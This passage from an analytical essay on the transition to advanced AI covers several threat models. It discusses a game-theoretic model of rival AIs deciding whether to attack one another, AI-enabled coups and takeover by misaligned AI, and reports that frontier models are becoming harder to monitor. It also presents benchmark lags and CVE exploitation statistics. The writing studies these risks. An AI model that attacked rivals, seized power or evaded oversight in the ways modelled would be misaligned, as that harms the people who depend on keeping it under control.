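Once the AIs can choose, the leader has to decide whether to attack its rival or leave it alone. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of not attacking. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*). With invented values of 100 for winning, 50 for not attacking and 0 for failing, the leader needs better than even odds. If failing is worth 49, almost as much as not attacking, a 2% chance is enough. If failing is worth −100, the leader needs more than 75%. A failed attack would be worse for the leader if the AIs depended on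 trading with one another, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that changing these incentives would be more practical than changing the lag or the speed of attacks directly.

Letting either AI attack or defend makes little difference, because the follower's attack succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and the leader may attack first while the follower is still preparing. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more, since an AI that may be behind has less reason to attack and more reason to defend. Real developers already have some of this uncertainty because they cannot see one another's unreleased models.

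More rivals also make a single winner less likely. An attacker has to beat each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have only a 59% chance of beating all five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an attacker needs longer to plan against rivals with different weaknesses. Rivals that all run the same open-weight model would lack this protection.

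They keep the other assumptions, including that there is only one round of conflict and that the AIs do not bargain, even though fighting harms both sides and they could usually do better by making a deal. They defend the no-bargaining assumption with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, that rational actors may still fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A follower that hands over resources to avoid an attack makes the leader stronger, and the leader can attack later anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same two problems to conflict between AI and people, and argues that both are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

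If AIs could make binding agreements, they might avoid war, but the world might not stay multipolar. An agreement that none of them could break and that settled all their conflicts would amount to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

A more serious difficulty is that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein took the model's idea of conflict from cybersecurity, where one intrusion might destroy an AI and one good defence might protect it for ever. They do not recommend the model for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. The same reservation applies to rival AIs whose owners have governments and armies behind them. Disabling a competitor's data centre might take days, but permanently disempowering the country it stands in would probably take far longer, and nuclear deterrence could prevent it.

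### Why the same lag can mean a growing gap

A developer that stays three months behind the leader may be falling further behind in what its AI can do. If capability grows by a factor of *g* each year, a leader that is *m* months ahead has *g*<sup>*m*/12</sup> times the follower's capability.

| Yearly growth in capability | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 times |
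| 10-fold | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times |

Automated research could cause this kind of acceleration. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has done what used to take six months. Both then work at double speed, so the follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap measured in work at the old speed has doubled from three months to six.

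A factor of 1.8 or 3.2 may or may not matter in a conflict, because "capability" here has to mean something countable, such as the amount of research an AI workforce completes in a month, and no formula converts that into military power. A small advantage might decide a contest to find a single flaw in a computer network but make no difference to a siege.

### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the leading developers was close to zero in October 2026, at least among publicly available models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and was closer to the frontier than any Google model had been since February.

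Open-weight models are further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each model, it counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

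These lags have followed no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Other measures, and tests of particular skills, give lags of about four to seven months.

| What the test measures | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
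| Length of task that models can complete | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models generally lagged closed ones by three months, and the June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla, which promotes open models, is more hopeful about them in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report uses METR's data to put the lag at 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. It also found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends lasted, open models would catch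 up in about eleven months, but this extrapolation deserves little weight because Epoch AI's average gap has widened.

The cybersecurity figures are the most relevant to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, since the attacks it describes are mainly cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached more than half a year earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the UK institute's range, which starts at a shorter lag. The furniture result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests that the longer lag is not limited to hacking. Open developers may be closest to closed ones on widely watched general benchmarks.

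A lag in days is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with an average gap of 8 points, but it also finds that the frontier has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lag in time cannot be converted reliably into a gap in points, or the reverse.

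These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a closed developer had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and Kimi's developer had published its model at once, the real lag at Kimi's release would have been about five months instead of two. Open developers also test their models before release, so the real lag could be shorter than that. Outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing when each developer finished training. The apparent tie at the top is uncertain for the same reason, since two companies with equal products may have quite unequal models in-house.

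With these reservations about the figures, the Lag-Attack-Defense model suggests that open-weight followers, which lag by several months, would offer little protection against a leader that could carry out an attack in days. The rivals most likely to keep the world multipolar are the other leading companies, whose lag may be weeks or less. The outcome therefore depends on a few firms staying nearly level with each other.

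### What closes gaps and what widens them

Followers can learn a great deal from a leader's products. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower does not need the leader's parameters or training data, and it avoids much of the trial and error of finding out what good answers look like.

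Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe distillation as part of a longer cycle. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out how and copy it. They ran benchmarks typical of each era and found that the time open models took to catch up roughly halved from one era to the next.

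This need not contradict Epoch AI's finding that the lag has grown slightly. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of an era, which is a fixed target, whereas Epoch AI compared open models with a frontier that keeps advancing. Developers of open models can copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be further behind if breakthroughs also come faster.

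Ideas also spread when researchers publish methods, or change jobs and take with them knowledge of which experiments failed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is close behind the leader. Theft could close a gap most abruptly, since a copy of the leader's parameters would bring a thief almost level immediately. The thief would still need enough computers to run the copy and the skill to improve it.

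Competition may also limit what the leaders can spend. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the frontier laboratories' profits, though they think the laboratories' outlook is better than that. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If the business of hosting open models keeps growing at the leaders' expense, they will have less money for the next generation of models.

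Computing power favours the leaders. Epoch AI reports that spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A follower may copy a model and still lack the hardware to use it on the same scale. With a tenth of the computers, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, so its AI workforce is at a large disadvantage even if the models score equally on benchmarks.

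Automated research would add to this advantage, because a leader with more computers and better models could run more experiments. In the earlier example, the calendar lag stayed at three months only because the follower's research eventually sped up as much as the leader's. If a chip shortage limited the follower to a smaller speed-up, the calendar lag would grow too.

A leading developer can widen the gap further by not releasing its best model. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they may not even know which advance to copy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The other two are AI workers loyal only to an institution's leader, and secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Withholding a model costs a company revenue, which has so far been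 a strong reason to release. That reason weakens if the model is worth more doing research inside the company than it would earn from customers.

Up to 2026, leaders sold access to most of what they built. The lags between leaders and followers recorded in that period are good evidence that secrets leak and that followers copy quickly under those conditions. They are much weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its best system private and uses it to build the next one.

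### How likely is it that a few people end up in control?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought, Torges (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. A group controls the future if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it. Torges sets aside cases in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

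More than half of this risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, to which Torges gives a probability of 2–10%. The autocracy might steal model parameters, sabotage its competitors, find a different technical approach or build faster. Its leader already faces few checks at home. The other large route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which would not require any of them to pull ahead.

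Routes in which company leaders act alone add up to only about 8%. Torges reasons that a company could fail even if it is well ahead of its competitors, because its own government can watch its power grow and intervene. This is a useful correction to models that treat developers as the only players, since a wide lead in AI may end up benefiting whoever can give the developer orders.

Torges acknowledges that the ranges combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The total is the sum of the ranges' midpoints, which can overstate the risk. The midpoint of 2–10% is 6%, but someone who thinks in ratios would use the geometric mean, which is about 4.5%. Torges accepts that the total could be a few percentage points lower, or about 25% with less likely routes included.

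The other 77% includes unipolar futures as well as multipolar ones. Torges gives a country about a 70% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a democracy that did so could keep control in the hands of its voters. The world would then be unipolar but not controlled by 25 people. The estimate is also conditional on alignment being solved, so it excludes takeover by a misaligned AI acting on its own behalf, which is one of the outcomes that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind.

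The estimate for almost every route depends on the 70% figure, and Torges is fairly uncertain about it. If the true figure were 35% and nothing else changed, the overall estimate would drop from 23% to roughly 12%.

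## Why is the period in which AI overtakes people dangerous?

AI acquires some of the abilities that confer power earlier than others. A government might have AI that outperforms its programmers years before it has AI that can help negotiate a treaty. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who study the risks of advanced AI, therefore describe a separate transition in each field. They think the order of these transitions could determine how dangerous the period is.

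### Three stages in each field

Kulveit and Hadshar divide a field's history into a human period, a cyborg period and an AI period. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and together they outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing useful and may make the results worse. Chess and go have passed through all three. A field could skip the cyborg period or stay in it for decades, as Kulveit and Hadshar think global supply chains have done.

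They focus most on fields in which greater skill brings greater power, including AI research, alignment research, persuasion, coordination between people, the spread of ideas through a culture, and the long-term planning needed to run a company. Progress in one field affects the others. For example, automated research could produce better methods of persuasion, and automated persuasion could turn the public against some kinds of research.

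If AI takes over AI research first, new models would arrive faster and faster while diplomats still negotiate at the old speed and safety researchers have no more help than before. If AI becomes good at coordination first, governments could use it to agree on limits before anyone builds the most powerful systems. It would also help if alignment research sped up before the rest of AI research. Culture could also change early, with less predictable results. A new ideology might push governments to nationalise AI companies, or persuade people that handing power to AI is virtuous.

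Kulveit and Hadshar expect people to make the most important decisions during cyborg periods. People working with AI then have more power than people had before and a better idea of what very advanced systems will look like, while they can still change course. The extra power could equally go to people who use it badly, and the period might be so short that it feels like a crisis.

Governments might still begin to coordinate, even if late. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler argues that no country in an AI arms race can be confident of winning, because none can predict how fast AI will advance or what weapons its rivals will develop. As this uncertainty grows, governments may look for an alternative to racing, and AI could help them find deals too complex to negotiate unaided and build the systems to verify them. He does not expect governments to stop competing now, but he wants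 them to have plans ready. His argument is weakest if one country becomes confident of winning, and he notes that its adversary might then strike first.

### Four fields in 2026

To tell which stage a field has reached, researchers need to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. None of the main measurements from 2026 covers all three.

In mathematics, the best evidence is a single proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*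 (2026). This suggests that the cyborg period may be close to its end, but one success is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check every step of an answer.

Both AI and doctors have been scored on medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

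The system did much better than the doctors it was compared with, but hospitals would normally send such hard cases to specialists, and Microsoft did not test specialists. It also did not test doctors working with the system, so the study cannot show whether diagnosis is in its cyborg period or already past it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

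*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 managed 41.3% just over a year later, a sixteenfold rise. That score does not mean that AI could do 41.3% of a freelancer's job, because the index counts only finished projects, and a freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want. But a client who can recognise poor work might already do best by trying the AI first and hiring a professional when it fails.

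AI is much weaker at judging safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is less than two standard errors above chance. Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals will work. A model could also be poor at choosing research projects but good at carrying them out.

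| Field | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No overall score | No overall score | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Diagnosis of very hard cases | 83% | 22%, or 36% with references | No result |
| Freelance projects | 41.3% match or beat a professional | The professional sets the standard | No result |
| Judging safety proposals | 60% | 77% (estimate) | No result |

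The percentages measure different things, so they cannot rank the fields precisely, but they suggest an unfavourable order. AI is strongest where somebody can check the answer, as in writing code and proving theorems, and weakest at deciding which safety research is worth doing. Coordination has no comparable measurement. People also have to supervise the systems they work with, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in December that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

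### How yearly risks add up

A short transition is not necessarily safer than a long one. The chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe is e<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the sum of the hazards over all the years, and a year's hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe might strike in that year.

A hazard of 2% a year for ten years and a hazard of 10% a year for two years both give a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.2. In either case, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 18%. Shortening the transition from ten years to two therefore reduces the risk only if the yearly hazard rises less than fivefold.

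Whether it would rise that much depends on where the risk comes from. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a condition, so it grows with time. For instance, as long as nobody can deflect asteroids, each extra year brings another chance of a collision. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, such as a world with superintelligence, and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

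*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses similar arithmetic to argue that faster technological progress often lowers total risk. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, a civilisation that progresses twice as fast spends half as long at each dangerous level. Goff (2025) explains this with a graph of the hazard over time, in which acceleration squeezes the curve sideways and shrinks the area under it. In the example above, ten years at 2% would become five, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 18% to under 10%.

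Unlike state risks, step risks do not fall just because progress is faster. Suppose progress requires 20 dangerous experiments, each with a hazard of 1%. Doing them sooner leaves the total at 0.2. But if researchers who rush have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, each experiment becomes more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accept that faster growth raises the total if the hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. There can then be a safest speed, which is above zero if there is any state risk.

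In an invented example, a faster transition lowers the total state risk but raises the total step risk. The transition takes 10/*s* years at speed *s*. The state hazard is 1% a year at any speed, and the step hazard is *s*² % a year, so doubling the speed quadruples the yearly step hazard.

| Speed | Length | Yearly hazard | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 years | 1.01% | 1.01 | 64% |
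| Half | 20 years | 1.25% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Normal | 10 years | 2% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Double | 5 years | 5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Five times | 2 years | 26% | 0.52 | 41% |

In this case, the normal speed is the safest. If the state hazard were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the safest transition would take about 32 years. People who disagree about slowing AI down may therefore agree on the arithmetic and disagree only about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI.

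According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of a world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. This favours patience, at least if people use the extra time to make the step safer. A delay does not help if it only lets more competitors catch up and rush the last stage together.

The risks of a pause also depend on when it happens. Pausing before anyone has built a dangerous system prolongs only the older risks. Once criminals can use AI for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, a pause that leaves those systems in circulation prolongs the new risks too. A plan to pause in the middle of the transition therefore needs defences that work during the pause.

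Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and concludes that development should move faster. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without large advances in medicine, so for them delay is a serious state risk, and even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. He had planned to work out the timing that minimises existential risk, but left that for future work.

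### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in 2025 that a faster transition would be different and more difficult, because people and institutions cannot speed up as much as technology. The arithmetic does not account for this, because it only shortens the time taken by the same steps.

If everything invented, discovered and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

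If technology and human thought both sped up tenfold, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology advances at its normal pace but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

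They expect such speed because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If, to take invented figures, AI did 1% as much research as people and this ratio grew 25-fold a year, AI would do about a quarter as much as people after one year and just over six times as much after two.

More research effort does not always bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Slow experiments could prevent a tenfold speed-up. If a fifth of the time needed for an advance is spent on experiments that can't be sped up, progress can be at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. At that rate, a century of progress would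 take twenty years, which is still much too fast for institutions that need a decade to negotiate a treaty. The main argument therefore holds even if progress is considerably slower than forecast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would face important decisions, some hard to reverse, faster than they could think them through. They do not argue that faster progress would be worse overall. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and AI could give leaders better advice.

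Governments may also become less able to make good decisions just when they most need to. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* focuses on the gap between the widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. If AI displaces many office workers at once, voters may support drastic policies, whether or not they are sensible. Countries without access to the best systems may fall behind economically, and some may go to war before a rival gets stronger. Leicht cites Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914 as cases in which fear of a rival's future strength fuelled escalation. Legislators would also face so many urgent warnings that they might miss the important ones. The argument is strongest if the gap lasts years, and would not apply if human-level AI led to superintelligence within weeks.

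### Which problems can wait for better AI

If aligned superintelligence could solve every later problem, people could concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is sensible for some problems. For example, there is little point in people carrying out a huge search for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster.

They would start work now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the chance to solve it will disappear first. They would also start now if early work could make AI's help available sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it.

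| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology and technology that shapes people's preferences | Mostly | Both will probably arrive late |
| A leader who uses AI to seize power | No | The leader could succeed with weaker AI and then control the stronger AI |
| Norms for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting them now, and they may last for decades |
| A deal between rivals to share power | No | The winner of the race will have no reason to agree |
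| Government access to AI advice | No | Officials may need years to change procurement rules and learn to trust it |

A deal between rivals to share resources depends on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose the United States and China could each choose between a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting everything. The average share is the same, but most people would much prefer the guarantee, since the first 20% is worth far more to them than the last. Once one country has won, though, it can keep everything, so an earlier promise to share is useful only if the winner cannot break it. The same problem prevents rational rivals from bargaining in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

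Governments can also postpone a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people could use superintelligence to help decide how to govern space.

Leicht is more sceptical about early planning. He thinks most policies written now for superintelligence will address the wrong problems, because nobody knows what the systems will be like or what governments will be capable of by then. He would rather prepare for lost jobs, widen access to AI and help officials understand it. This is a good objection to detailed rules for technology that does not exist, but a weaker one to limits on a leader's power. The danger of a coup does not depend on the technical details of superintelligence, and the people who would gain from a coup may later be strong enough to block any limits.

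### Does the danger pass?

Many people who worry about the transition also expect the world to be much safer afterwards. They call the present a time of perils, an idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has made humanity powerful enough to destroy itself, but if humanity survives long enough to manage the danger, it can expect a long and safe future. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives.

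The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this fall in risk needs its own argument. People usually think risk is high because technology is powerful, he points out. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to imply that risk will stay high or rise.

He shows how much depends on the answer. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected future is worth only (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 centuries like this one. Preventing a catastrophe now gains little if another is likely to follow soon. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if risk stays at 20% a century during the time of perils and then falls.

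| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are inadequate. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no sign that it will become wise enough to cut risk by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not from a hostile superintelligence that could follow them there.

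Thorstad takes an economic argument by Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety, and risk rises at first and then falls. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also send one towards it. Governments also spend too little on preventing global disasters, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough, so much of the disagreement is about how well governments will behave.

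Thorstad left out an important argument, that AI could end the time of perils, because he thought it raised too many questions for a single paper. Most replies to him start with that argument. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects to treating AI as a constant yearly hazard. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the main danger from superintelligence comes from creating it, people who survive its creation do not face that danger again every year.

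Rendall adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might also suppress the other risks. He thinks there could be a 5–10% chance that this, or something else, secures humanity's long-term survival. Even 5% would change the calculation completely, putting the chance of surviving 10,000 years at around 1 in 20. The 5% is his subjective judgement, and a commenter asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%.

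Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, doubts the AI version of the argument. He lists 18 premises it may need, including that aligned AI will be able to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be less than 2%. Bernard warns that they do not form a strict logical argument and that some may be unnecessary. Several concern the moral value of a long future, so someone could reject those premises and still expect risk to fall.

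The replies show that AI risk need not stay at its peak rate for ever, but not that total risk will fall to almost nothing. The route that Rendall describes in most detail relies on a singleton. In a multipolar world, no single actor could suppress every danger, and the risks from independent actors add up. Ten actors that each posed a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year would together pose a risk of about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. To be safe in the long run, they would need defences and agreements that kept working as technology advanced.

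## Can defences keep up as dangerous abilities spread?

When no single actor can suppress every danger, safety depends on how many people can cause a disaster and how well others can defend against them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that such a world could end in disaster. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

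Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

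Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Hundreds of cities would probably be destroyed, because a large enough population will include people with almost any motive. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. But if the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

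Bostrom regards whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do increasing damage. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else.

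### How the risks from many actors combine

If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

Over ten years, the twenty actors in the second row have an 87% chance of causing at least one disaster. The last two rows show that making the typical actor a hundred times safer barely reduces the risk if a hundred times as many actors get access.

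In reality, actors' chances of causing a disaster are linked. Suppose all twenty use the same AI model and can cause a disaster only if its safeguards fail. If the safeguards have a 1% chance of failing each year, and every actor succeeds when they do, the yearly chance of any disaster is 1%, compared with 18% for independent actors. But a year in which the safeguards fail brings twenty disasters, so the expected number is 0.2 a year in both cases. One attack can also make another more or less likely. Bostrom expects a first attack with an easy weapon to give other people the idea, but governments might respond by tightening security.

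Wide access helps defenders too. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* describes a future that is more secure because almost everyone has powerful AI. Much depends on who gets a tool first, since software developers who search their code before criminals do can remove flaws that the criminals would have used. The speed of repairs also matters, because a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install the fix.

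Another problem for defenders is that an attacker needs only one way in. If a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix 990, ten remain. But if both sides search with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the remaining ten may be hard for anyone to find. A defence that provably blocks every attack of a certain kind would be better still.

### What attackers do with known flaws

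Software security has the best data on this contest. Researchers record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are known as CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

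Many of the flaws existed before anyone reported them, so a longer catalogue does not show that software has become worse. The number that attackers exploit is more informative. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws exploited at a steady 1.4% or so, but Garrity (2026), in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that it had fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost exactly as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Flaws that researchers had found with AI were no more likely than others to be exploited.

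A steady share still means more exploited flaws when the total is growing this fast. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If the share was still 1.4% when the catalogue passed 100,000 in mid-November, about 1,400 flaws would have been exploited by then. Evidence of an attack often emerges months later, so the figures for recent flaws will probably rise. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

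Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, found a clearer increase. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month (Greig 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that are already public and have a patch. For these flaws, the defenders' problem is getting everyone to install the patch in time.

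### Why finding flaws can outrun fixing them

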